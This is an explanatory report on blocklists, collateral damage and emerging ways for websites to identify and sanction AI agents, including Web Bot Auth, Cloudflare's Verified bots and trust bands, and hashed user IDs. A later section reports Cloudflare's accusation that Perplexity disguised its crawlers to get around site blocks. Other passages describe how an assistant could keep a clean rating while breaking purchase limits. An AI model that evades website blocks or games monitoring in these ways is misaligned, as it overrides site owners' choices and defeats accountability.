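An innocent person can end up on the wrong side of a blocklist for quite different reasons:

- **A wrong listing.** The keeper lists an address or domain that nobody used for abuse, for example because of a typing mistake or a faulty spam detector.
- **A correct listing of a shared identifier.** Someone did use the address or domain for abuse, but other people use it too.
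- **A provoked listing.** Someone deliberately causes a blocklist to list an innocent party.

Deleting a wrong listing solves the problem, but if the listing is correct and the address is shared, deleting it also lets the abuser back in. These studies mostly measure the harm from listing shared addresses. Ramanathan and colleagues did not check whether each listed address had been used for abuse, so the rate of wrong listings can't be calculated from their figures.

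Complaints from senders don't provide a rate of wrongful blocking either. In IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, a company with four employees says its emails went to spam folders, some with phishing warnings. The article also cites a survey in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders, but some of them may have deserved to be there. In *Notes from a Senior Editor*, Turner complains that Spamhaus listed him and 126 other innocent people, although his mail server had sent no spam. Turner considers this a mistake, but a blocklist keeper who lists a whole range of addresses on purpose might consider the listing correct.

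The measured harm from blocking a shared identifier also depends on what researchers count. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the addresses on several blocklists hosted only one domain, and concluded that modern lists cause minimal collateral damage. But blocking the other half could still do a lot of harm. If 99 listed addresses host one website each and the hundredth hosts a million, the list blocks nearly a million innocent websites even though 99% of its entries harm no bystanders.

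Habib and colleagues found several IP addresses that each served more than nine million domains in use, and only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves. In 2022, Austrian internet providers followed a court order to block certain websites by IP address. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated websites.

Provoked listings are also a practical risk. *HADES Attack*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, showed that outsiders could get innocent mail servers listed by 14 of the 29 blocklist providers studied. People would have similar motives to manipulate a blocklist for agents, since a company could gain customers if websites blocked a rival's assistant.

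### A million users behind one assistant

Traffic from an AI assistant can look to a website much like traffic from a carrier-grade NAT. Hsu and colleagues studied a popular AI search engine that fetches web pages when its users ask questions, and found that its traffic had the smooth daily rise and fall of an address shared by a very large number of people. The indexing crawlers of ordinary search engines did not show this pattern.

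Suppose an assistant has a million users and 0.1% of them misbehave. Blocking the whole service stops 1,000 abusers and shuts out 999,000 honest users. A narrower sanction could shut out far fewer honest users, but this depends on how accurately someone can identify the abusers and whether they are concentrated in a few places.

For the comparison below, suppose the users belong to 2,000 business customers, each with 500 users and its own domain. If the abusers are spread at random, about 787 of these customers will have at least one. If the abusers are concentrated, perhaps 900 of the 1,000 belong to ten customers.

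| What the sanction falls on | Abusers stopped | Honest users shut out | Honest users shut out per abuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users, with no mistakes | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual users, with some mistakes | 800 | 999 | 1.2 |
| Ten customers' domains, abusers concentrated | 900 | 4,100 | 4.6 |
| 787 customers' domains, abusers spread at random | 1,000 | about 392,500 | about 390 |
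| The whole service | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |

The second row assumes that the operator finds 80% of abusers and wrongly accuses only 0.1% of honest users. Even then, the operator shuts out more honest users than abusers, because there are so many more honest users. Sanctioning individuals still does far less harm than blocking the service, but it requires a way to correct mistakes. The website and the operator must also agree on which user made a request, perhaps through a scrambled identifier that hides the user's name.

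Sanctioning a customer's domain works well if some businesses use the assistant mainly for abuse, but badly if nearly every business has a few employees who misbehave. An operator could tell which is true from its own records, but a website that sees only the assistant's address could not.

Blocking the whole service can still be worthwhile if each abuser does enough damage. In the ticket example, the assistant opens forty accounts with a limit of four tickets each, so one user can buy 160 tickets, which is 156 more than the rules allow. If 1,000 users do this, they take 156,000 tickets from other buyers. Blocking the service would do more good than harm if, on average, losing the assistant on this site hurts an honest user less than about 16% as much as missing out on a ticket hurts a buyer. This is quite possible, because most of the 999,000 honest users may never want a ticket, and the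 rest can buy one themselves.

If airlines, shops and banks all use a shared blocklist to block the assistant because of what happened on the ticket site, nearly all of its honest users lose access to some service, while the ticket site is no better protected than by its own block. Sharing the listing is easier to justify if the abusive users are also abusing the other sites, or if it puts enough pressure on the operator to remove them.

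### Harm as a way to make a host act

Escalating listings rely on harm to bystanders to give a host's customers a reason to complain. In 2003 a participant on the NANOG mailing list forwarded an email from someone at a university that used Spamhaus's blocklist. The email described escalation as standard for many blocklists and warned that it could reach the mail servers of the host's own internet provider. Someone from Spamhaus replied that this described another blocklist, SPEWS, not Spamhaus.

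Another NANOG participant that year distinguished between collateral damage from blocking a spammer's site, which can also stop the site's ordinary email, and from escalation, which extends the block to addresses with no demonstrated abuse. The participant said that one blocklist caused no such problems until its keeper escalated because internet providers had not responded, and that Spamhaus rarely escalated. The distinction matters when judging a blocklist's accuracy, because better detection of spammers will not reduce the harm to a host's honest customers if the keeper lists them on purpose.

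Spamhaus justifies pressuring networks by arguing that the police and courts are often far too slow to stop abuse. It therefore expects any network that wants its users' mail accepted to enforce anti-abuse rules on all of its customers and on their customers. Dark Reading's *Spamhaus Shows What's Next For Block Listing* suggested extending this to hosting companies and domain sellers, which receivers would block according to scores for how much abuse they allow.

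The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the operator responds. Suppose that websites block the assistant with a million users, and that its 1,000 abusers would otherwise continue for a year. If the operator removes them after one day and the sites lift the block, 999,000 honest users lose one day of access and the sites avoid 365,000 days of abuse, counting each abuser separately. Honest users therefore lose less than three days of access for each day of abuse prevented. If the operator takes 30 days, they lose about 82 days, and if it never responds, they lose 999. These figures assume that the abusers do not return and that nobody replaces them, so they are the best case for each response time.

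A short block that gets the operator to act can therefore do less harm than a narrower one that lasts for years. But the people imposing the block do not know beforehand which kind it will be. A keeper could reduce the risk by warning the operator first and setting a date for the block to expire unless someone renews it.

Customers also need to know whom to blame before they can put pressure on their internet provider. Someone behind a carrier-grade NAT who keeps getting CAPTCHAs will probably blame the website, since most people do not know that they share an IP address. The provider may therefore receive few complaints even if thousands of its customers are affected. It may also be unable to identify the abuser from a complaint that gives only the shared address.

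Deliberate pressure should work better on AI assistants. If an assistant tells its users that a ticket site has blocked it, they know which company to complain to, and many can switch to another assistant. The operator can also search its records for the users who opened the fake accounts. The same block on a mobile provider in Somalia could shut out thousands of people who don't know why and may have no other provider.

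## How websites identify and sanction agent operators today

A website can judge an agent by its record only if it can recognise the agent when it comes back. Many agents identify themselves in the *user agent*, a line of text that names the program making a request, and some operators publish the IP addresses their agents use. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that any program can copy another's user agent, and that an operator that rents servers uses the host's addresses, which may still have a bad reputation from earlier customers. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, want agents to sign their requests instead, and their draft standard describes how Web Bot Auth would do this.

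### How an agent signs a request

Suppose the operator of the ticket-buying assistant owns the domain assistant.example. Signing would work like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a file at a reserved place on assistant.example. This file is the *key directory*.
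3. Whenever the assistant requests a page from the ticket site, it adds three lines to the request. One gives the address of the key directory. Another states what the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires. The third is the signature itself, which must cover at least the ticket site's name and the directory's address.
4. The ticket site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

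The request is *verified* if the signature is valid, and *invalid* if a check fails. If the site can't get the key, for example because the operator's server is down, the request is *unverified*. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep this last result separate, since an outage isn't evidence of dishonesty.

A successful check shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at assistant.example. The ticket site can then count, slow down or block requests under that name, even if the operator moves to another host. The check does not show which company is behind the name, whether the assistant is harmless or who asked for the tickets.

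The signature also doesn't stop whitewashing. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an operator can abandon one address and set up another, and they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. The draft also lets an operator publish its keys at an ordinary web address instead of the reserved one. Each such address counts as a separate identity, so an operator could create a thousand identities on one domain for free. A site could block the whole domain, but if the domain belongs to a company that lets its customers publish files there, the block would affect all of them.

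Signatures also give attackers a new way to damage an innocent operator's record. If a signature covers only the required minimum, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to any other request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and operators can reduce the risk further by also signing the address of the page they want. A stolen private key is worse because the thief can sign requests to any site. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites will accept it until they refresh their copies of the directory. In the draft's example, they may keep a copy for a day.

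### How it compares with DKIM

DKIM, the email standard for signing messages, also uses a private key and a published public key, but the two systems differ in several ways that affect reputation.

| | DKIM | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | The message body and selected header lines | At least the site's name and the key directory's address; the contents only if the operator chooses |
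| Where the receiver finds the key | The signing domain's DNS records | A file on the web, normally on the operator's domain |
| Who can receive a reused signature | Any number of recipients | Only the same site, until the signature expires |
| Identifier for the individual user | Optional, with a meaning the domain's owner decides | None |
| Link to a name that people see | DMARC compares the domain with the "From" line | No equivalent |
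| Unsigned traffic | Gmail may refuse it from bulk senders | Each site decides |
| Status | Finished standard | Draft |

An agent's signature for the ticket site does not work on an airline's site. This limit on reuse improves on DKIM, which does not stop a spammer from re-sending one signed message to many people.

With either method, the signer may only have forwarded the message or request. xueyuan (2024) sent *Proposed W3C Charter* from an address at W3C, a web standards body, but it reached readers of an IETF mailing list with a signature from ietf.org. Agents' requests can also pass through intermediaries. In an example by Meunier and Major, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers, and both sign the request. The browser's signature can cover the agent's, which records that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but this does not prove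 that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

A valid signature is also of little use by itself. When McKenna (2025) emailed the Web Bot Auth group's mailing list, a spam filter took 0.2 points off the message's spam score for its DKIM results and 1.9 for its wording. The filter's threshold for spam was 5 points. A signature is useful mainly because it lets a receiver connect a message with the sender's earlier behaviour.

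### Where the standard stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group for Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. It planned to send the main specifications for final review by April 2026, according to its history of the group, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working-group draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Companies already use earlier versions of the text.

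Some of the delay may come from disagreement about the purpose. At a meeting in November 2025, several participants asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). One also warned that anyone could publish somebody else's public key at their own address. The September draft requires each signature to cover the address of the key directory, so a copied public key is of little use without the private key.

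A rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), is meant to let websites admit wanted bots and limit their traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. This would protect privacy, but a site that can't tell who sent a request can't add it to an operator's record. The IETF's agenda (2026) for the group's July meeting gave each proposal 40 minutes.

Even a finished standard would leave out most of what accountability requires. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes assigning reputation to bots and authenticating the people who use them. Email's signing standards likewise leave each mail provider to judge a sender's conduct.

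### Cloudflare's rules for Verified bots

Cloudflare already makes such judgements about bots for the many websites that use its services. It keeps a list of approved bots and agents, and Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets out two requirements for joining:

- **Honest identification.** The bot must identify itself through Web Bot Auth, a published list of IP addresses with a stable user agent, or a DNS lookup that connects its address to a name.
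- **Non-abusive behaviour.** The bot must keep to a reasonable request rate and obey *robots.txt*, a file in which a website tells bots which pages to leave alone. Cloudflare must not have seen it evading websites' preferences or attacking them.

An older, undated copy of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* also required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare could not otherwise find the bot in its sampled data. A student who runs one agent would probably not qualify, however well the agent behaved.

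Grounds for removal include traffic that doesn't match the bot's stated purpose and, for AI crawlers, ignoring the delay between requests specified in robots.txt. An operator can also be removed without intending any harm, if an attacker takes over its addresses or it leaves a security flaw unfixed. This is strict, but a hijacked agent with approved status could do a lot of damage. The threat of removal also gives operators a reason to keep their systems secure, just as the spam rankings did for the medical centre.

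Removal from the list of Verified bots is a weaker sanction than it used to be. *Your site, your rules* describes the separate controls for search, agents and AI training that Cloudflare introduced in July 2026. A commentary, *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, notes that a website now admits a Verified bot only if it allows that bot's category. If a newspaper refuses all training crawlers, even a well-behaved one is blocked, so removing it from the list would not change its access to that site.

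The same commentary describes a problem with crawlers that do several jobs. Googlebot collects pages for both search and training, so a site that blocked it to avoid training would also disappear from Google's search results. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation, which is part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. It also announced new controls that let sites refuse training but stay in search. Few websites could realistically block these crawlers completely, which may explain why Cloudflare reached an arrangement with their operators.

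### When the operator is not the one giving orders

Cloudflare labels every Verified bot either *direct* or *intermediary*. A direct bot works for one operator, and nobody else can send requests under its name. An intermediary acts for many users, who each decide what it does.

In August 2025, Cloudflare introduced "signed agents" as a class separate from its Verified bots. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which visits web addresses to check them, was a Verified bot because one team controlled everything it did and signed it with its own key. Browser Rendering, the remote browser that URL Scanner uses, did not qualify as a Verified bot because it did whatever its customers asked. The first outside members of the new class included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, a company that rents out remote browsers.

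A website may trust an intermediary's operator but has no particular reason to trust everyone who uses the service. Browserbase said Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. A signature can show that Browserbase makes this assertion but not that it is true, so Browserbase would have to check its customers and remove those who misbehave, as an email delivery company has to do with the shops whose newsletters it sends.

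Cloudflare is experimenting with a header, an extra line in the request, that passes on information about the user. The website could then apply its rules to the user as well as to the service that carried out the user's instructions.

### Checking behaviour after approval

An operator that passes an entry check could start behaving badly the next day. On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that keeps monitoring bots after they are approved. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the system was already running inside the company but was not yet available to customers.

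Cloudflare's system checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down, pauses or carries on at the same speed when a website sends error 429 ("too many requests"), according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026). Cloudflare combines these observations into a *trust band*, a range that shows how consistently the bot has respected website owners' wishes over time. It separately estimates the risk of each request, which can change from one moment to the next.

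Bots that keep ignoring websites' instructions fall to a lower band. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public statistics site, and later to let each customer choose the band at which it starts treating a bot's traffic differently. It has not announced a date. AiSeek reports neither a numerical scale nor a score for any named bot, so there is no compliance rate for judging how well approved bots behave. Google, by contrast, publishes its complaint limits for bulk email senders.

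Graded penalties make more sense than a choice between approval and removal because, as Hamdani and Klement argue, very harsh penalties can discourage precautions. With several penalty levels, an operator can improve its standing by halving its violations, even if it doesn't eliminate them all.

Publishing the bands might also help, especially with faults that operators don't know about. Public reports helped with the worst senders in the American spam trial. But an AI company that gains valuable data by ignoring robots.txt has more reason to put up with a bad rating than an organisation with a hijacked computer does.

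The measurements fit crawlers better than agents that act for people. The ticket assistant could keep a perfect record on both measures by opening its forty accounts slowly, reading only permitted pages and stopping whenever the site sent error 429. To catch it, Cloudflare would need the ticket site to report that the accounts broke its purchase limit, and would have to decide whether to believe the report.

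A popular assistant could also get a worse rating than it deserves. Like a shared IP address, it can exceed a shop's rate limit because many people are using it at once. The shop will then send error 429 even though no customer has done anything unusual. The assistant can protect its rating by making some customers wait.

### The Perplexity case

Cloudflare's main precedent for sanctioning an operator is the case of Perplexity, a company whose AI service answers questions using web pages. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks, and described the evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

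Cloudflare began investigating Perplexity after customers complained that it could still read their pages, even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked its two declared bots. Cloudflare then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It told all bots to stay away from them and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these domains, the service still gave detailed answers about their content.

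Cloudflare says that after a site blocked Perplexity's crawler, requests arrived from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and from several autonomous systems. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. If both ranges are right, about 11% to 23% of the total was disguised.

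Perplexity disputed this. It said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, whose remote browsers many companies use, for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling the web.

The first argument could undermine Cloudflare's count of disguised requests. Cloudflare identified these requests using machine learning and network signals, and outsiders can't check how well it separated Perplexity from other users of the same services. The argument explains the test-domain results less well. Perplexity's answers contained material from pages that were new and hidden from search engines, so Perplexity must have obtained that material, whichever company's browser fetched the pages.

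The second argument has some force against robots.txt, which websites wrote mainly for crawlers. In Cloudflare's test, a person had asked about each site. But the sites had also directly blocked Perplexity's declared bots, and a user's question doesn't give an assistant permission to return while hiding its identity. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose user-directed bot stopped both when robots.txt disallowed access and when it met a block page, so an assistant that serves individual users can respect a refusal.

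Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of Verified bots and added the disguised crawler to its rule for blocking AI crawlers, which was available to all customers, including non-paying ones. Where a block worked, Perplexity drew on other sources and gave less specific answers. The blocks incapacitated Perplexity in the sense that it lost access to some pages. They also harmed its users, who had nothing to do with how it collected information.

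It is unclear whether the sanction also deterred Perplexity. Cloudflare predicted that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once it published its findings, but Perplexity could have changed either by obeying the blocks or by disguising itself better. A summary on thenote.app, written before Cloudflare's rule changes of September 2026, still described Perplexity as delisted and blocked. Cloudflare's page on Verified bots gives Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant, but under "legacy categories", so the entry may be out of date. In October Cloudflare cited the delisting as a reason for continuous checks, which might have caught the conduct earlier and allowed a milder first response.

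### Blocking one user of a shared assistant

Perplexity itself was accused of the offence, so it was right to direct the penalty at the operator. When a user is to blame, the site needs a way to act against that user. *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents*, a July 2025 presentation from Google's bot-detection service, proposed that agent operators separate each user's traffic under a pseudonym. A website could then build a record for each user without learning anyone's name.

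Without this separation, according to the presentation, anti-abuse services would naturally keep a reputation for each operator, and bad users would lower it for the operator's other users. Google therefore wanted a feedback loop in which a website could tell an operator that a particular interaction was bad, and the operator could deal with the user. The spam trial suggests that private complaints may achieve little by themselves. They should work better when the operator knows it will lose access to websites if it ignores them.

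Cloudflare put forward a similar plan on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, which argues that agents hide users from websites and leave the websites to pay for disputed purchases and other problems. The plan starts from the "Intermediation Principle", which holds that users and websites should keep the same business relationship, and everyone involved the same security duties, whether or not an agent stands between them (quoted in Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). Under this principle, the woman who buys 160 tickets through an assistant should be as answerable to the ticket site as if she had opened the forty accounts herself. The operator should be accountable too, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

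The practical tool is a *Hashed User ID*. A hash is a calculation that turns information, such as an account number, into a string of characters. The same information always produces the same string, but it is difficult to recover the information from the string. If the assistant sends the ticket site such an identifier with every request, the site can see that one user is behind all forty accounts and block her without blocking the assistant's other users. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's customers could already act against single users of some agents in this way in November. They could also see which agents visited them, one of the features that Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) had introduced the day before.

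This would spare nearly all the honest users whom a block on the whole service would shut out. But the identifier belongs to an account with the assistant, not to a person. If the woman can open another account for 20 a month and make 4,680 by reselling her 156 extra tickets at a profit of 30 each, the subscription price will not stop her. The operator would have to recognise her when she returned, such as by her payment card.

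If the assistant sends the same user identifier to every website, the websites can share a list of abusers, but they can also combine what they know about each user's travel, shopping and health. If each website receives a different identifier, they can't easily compare records, and an abuser blocked by one can start again at the next. The operator could still link the identifiers, since it knows which account they belong to. It could then warn other websites about an abuser without revealing everything that user has done, though users would have to trust it with that power.

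Websites also have to trust the operator to assign user identifiers honestly. A service that people buy to get around purchase limits could invent a new identifier for every request. A site might notice that the service's users never seem to return and treat the whole service as suspect. Websites therefore still need to consider the operator's reputation, and can rely on punishing users individually only if the operator has a record of identifying them truthfully.

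### Who else is involved

Cloudflare wants to develop these ideas through a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which would take them to standards bodies. Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members when Rijo reported on it on 8 November, so it is hard to tell how much support the plan has among the operators who would have to supply the identifiers. The IETF's existing group can't adopt the plan under its current charter, which rules out authenticating users, so the coalition would need a change to that charter or another group.

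*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper, had already argued that anyone dealing with an agent must be able to verify who gave it authority. A hashed identifier shows only that the same account is acting again. That is enough to block a repeat offender, but a shop facing a disputed purchase needs evidence that the customer authorised it.

Payment companies have a direct interest in that evidence. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which shopping agents sign their requests to shops. Card networks could help hold users accountable, because banks normally check cardholders' identities and a new card is harder to get than a new account with an assistant.

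Amazon is also involved in the technical work. Its employee Ulas Kirazci and two Cloudflare engineers have drafted a "Signature Agent Card", a file that gives an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) leaves the agent to describe itself, so a dishonest operator can write whatever it likes. The card could still help a website spot a broken promise. If the ticket assistant's card lists a rate of ten requests a minute and the assistant makes 500, the site has a clear reason to complain. Guerreiro and colleagues last revised the proposal on 27 October 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it.

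## How sanctioned senders and agents come back

Signatures, trust bands and removal from approved lists all work best on an operator that keeps the same name. But many spammers expect to lose their domains and servers, and plan to replace them cheaply. Researchers have measured how they do this, partly from the seized records of a company that rented servers to criminals. Researchers have less evidence about agents, but an agent can now buy replacements by itself.

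### Domains that last a day

*Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers* (Hao, Thomas et al., 2013) examined the 12.8 million .com domains registered between March and July 2012. About 134,000 of them, or 1%, later appeared in a spam trap or on one of two blocklists.

More than 60% of the .com domains in the trap's mail appeared on only one day, and only 5% appeared over 60 days or more. A single trap receives a small sample of all spam, so spammers may have used some of these domains for longer. Hao and colleagues also suggest that blocklists may explain why the domains were used so briefly. If so, the lists were effective, but each listing cost the spammer little more than the price of another domain.

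That cost deters a spammer only if the listing comes quickly. Suppose a domain costs 10 dollars and earns a spammer 50 dollars a day, spread evenly. The spammer loses money if the domain is listed within about five hours, but if the listing takes a full day, the spammer makes a profit of 40 dollars, enough to buy four more domains.

By the end of October 2012, at least one of the two blocklists had listed 88% of the nearly 20,000 new domains that reached the trap. Listing domains late was therefore probably a bigger problem than missing them entirely.

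Spamhaus listed new spam domains much earlier than one of the other lists did, and even before they appeared in the trap. It told the researchers that it partly used information from the time of registration. Early listing leaves spammers less time to profit, but Spamhaus may penalise a domain for looking like a spammer's before it has sent anything, and an honest newcomer's domain could look the same.

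Registering domains in bulk is one sign of a spammer. Spammers registered half of their domains in groups of ten or more through the same registrar within five minutes, and more than a tenth in batches of over 200. They also re-registered expired names with a clean history, which may have helped them avoid suspicion at first. A rule against newly registered domains would have missed many of their names. At least half of the .com domains in the spam trap and on one blocklist were more than 60 days old, although some of these were legitimate names that spammers had only mentioned.

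Ten registrars sold about 70% of the spammers' domains but only 20% of all new .com domains. eNom, which had begun suspending illegal pharmacies' domains in 2010, sold the largest share of the spammers' domains, 27%. GoDaddy sold 31% of all new domains but only 4% of the spammers', so a registrar can be very large without attracting many spammers. Hao and colleagues think a few registrars could seriously hamper spammers if they acted. But the spammers could also just move elsewhere, as they did when the price of Chinese domains rose.

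### How abuse-tolerant hosts hid among honest ones

Spammers and other criminals also need servers. An *abuse-tolerant host*, often called a "bulletproof" host, knowingly rents servers to them. Many of these companies once ran their own networks, so others could block or disconnect all their customers at once, as happened to McColo. They responded by renting servers from legitimate hosts and reselling them.

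Alrwais, Liao and colleagues measured this shift in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*. They trained a program to recognise blocks of addresses that legitimate hosts had passed on to abusive resellers. Over nine months it found 39,000 such blocks in 3,200 autonomous systems. On examples with known answers, it found 98% of the abusive blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were not abusive. Spamhaus's hand-compiled list contained only 101 such blocks over the same period.

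The resellers' customers could move from block to block, and some of their domains survived for up to 12 months. Hosts did little to keep abusive resellers out. The researchers applied to two reseller programmes under an invented name and had working servers within days.

Prices depended on how much trouble a customer was likely to cause. A small virtual server for pirated material cost about $10 a month. For phishing, malware or botnets, prices ranged from $30 to $800.

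The best evidence on the economics comes from MaxiDed, an abuse-tolerant host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than seven years of its internal records. MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they rented from legitimate hosts, and it owned no network itself. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name, and MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale.

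The merchants' servers came from 394 legitimate hosts. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants could also use hundreds of others. Sanctioning hosts works poorly against this arrangement. At its busiest, MaxiDed had 1,620 active servers, so a typical host would have had only a handful of MaxiDed's customers among many honest ones. Blocking the host would mainly hurt the honest customers, and the abusers would move to another host.

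MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and got no refund if the legitimate host shut down their server. They limited this risk by renting for shorter periods when their activities were more likely to draw complaints, as the table shows.

| What the package allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Servers shut down early | Median days lost in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
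| Pirated files, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs and file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Link spam, unlicensed pharmacies, gambling | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning other people's machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking the source of traffic | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Customers in the last row lost a median of six days, or about $35 of rent at the median price, when a host shut them down. In reputation theory, this tiny loss is part of the *reset cost*. Permission to abuse a server was also cheap. The median price of servers that permitted abuse was 40% higher than that of ordinary servers for virtual machines and 54% higher for physical ones.

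Blocklists seem to have caught only a small part of the abuse. MaxiDed's customers used 3,573 registered domains in 2017. A Spamhaus list included 696 of them (19%), the most of any list that Noroozian and colleagues checked. The true detection rate was probably higher, because some customers were honest and others did things that lists of spam, phishing and malware domains aren't meant to cover, such as sharing pirated films.

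MaxiDed itself made a profit of only about $280,000 on revenue of $3.4 million over the whole period, before paying for staff and offices.

Its recorded costs came to 3.1 million dollars, and a 9% rise in them would have wiped out this profit. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest raising such hosts' costs, since blocking their supply of servers is unlikely to work.

MaxiDed's low profit is partly misleading, however. Its owners also ran a file-sharing business on its servers and left about $400,000 of that business's bills unpaid. The file-sharing business made $4.4 million in profit, so the owners might have kept the hosting company going at a loss.

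More recent descriptions suggest the model has lasted. According to Intel 471, a security company, criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers inside legitimate clouds and change addresses to avoid blocklists. Spamhaus says large carriers sometimes admit abusive hosts through poorly secured reseller schemes. It also says some smaller companies keep many honest customers to conceal a few abusive ones, and often apologise for "a really bad customer" when complaints mount.

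Upstream providers may not help either. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* says that many of them act against abusive customer networks only when the law compels them to.

### Agents that buy their own infrastructure

Until recently, a person usually had to open the accounts and enter the payment details for a new website. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could do this for their users. An agent can open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and receive an API token, a credential that lets it put software online. Cloudflare says a person can still be asked for permission but does not need to visit a control panel or enter a card number. Cloudflare built the scheme with the payment company Stripe, and it was in open beta in May, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts,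 Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026).

By default, an agent can spend up to 100 dollars a month with each provider. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* argues that this cap limits fraud but not abuse, because an attacker can use stolen cards or run many accounts at once. If a domain costs 10 dollars, one account at the limit can buy ten domains a month, and fifty accounts can buy 500.

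MailChannels describes the resulting infrastructure as "born clean". A new domain can have valid SPF and DKIM records from its first day, and it has no history to count against it. MailChannels expects mail providers to respond by becoming stricter with every new sender, so honest businesses would suffer for others' abuse. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts the same.

MailChannels sells abuse prevention and acknowledges that it is not neutral. It does not say how many abusive domains agents have bought through the scheme. Spammers were already buying hundreds of domains within minutes in 2012, so bulk registration is not new. The company's argument about skill is more convincing. Someone who could not previously set up a domain, a server and email authentication can now ask an agent to do it, which could increase the number of short campaigns even if experienced spammers gain little.

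MailChannels says that even a fast abuse investigation takes hours and that updating blocklists takes several more. An agent could finish a campaign and abandon its domain in that time.

The scheme could also make operators easier to trace, since one payment account may connect many domains that look unrelated from outside. MailChannels wants an agent's identity to follow it from the domain seller to the host and the email service. It points to AAuth, a draft standard that would let each company see which person or organisation had authorised the agent, and withdraw the permission if the agent misbehaved. A record attached to that person or organisation would survive the loss of a domain, but it would not help much if the person had used a stolen card.

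### Household connections

An abuser can also avoid blocks by using the addresses of people whom websites want to admit. A *residential proxy network* sells access to household internet connections. It routes its customers' requests through a phone, television box or computer in somebody's home, so the requests appear to come from that home's address. Residents may not know that an app or malicious software is sharing their connection. Intel 471 describes one service that offered household and mobile addresses as well as data centre addresses.

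Blocking these addresses mostly harms the households and, if their internet provider uses carrier-grade NAT, other customers who share the same address. The abuser switches to another household's address.

Acting against the network itself can be more effective. In January 2026 Google took legal action to shut down domains that IPIDEA, a very large residential proxy network, used to control devices and route traffic. By Google's own estimate, its measures reduced the number of devices available to the network by millions, though this does not show how many customers moved to a competitor. The case shows that a network with millions of household addresses can depend on a few domains of its own.

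### Agents on the user's own machine

Many agents have an innocent reason to use household connections, since they run on their users' computers. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents that operate a web browser in *FP-Agent*. Five of them ran locally, and four of those five did not use Web Bot Auth. A local agent can look to a website like a person using an ordinary browser.

The companies behind some local agents are well known. Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity offers the Comet browser. A website could complain to either company, but blocking the company's servers might not stop an agent whose requests come from a user's home.

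Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they turned on the AI-blocking tools in Cloudflare's free plan. Of the seven agents, the tools fully blocked only Manus, which was on Cloudflare's list of Verified bots and was probably recognised because it identified itself. The tools also stopped some requests from three other companies' servers, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. The agent that was open about its identity was therefore the only one to lose access in this test. Wang and colleagues did not test Cloudflare's paid tools, which may do better.

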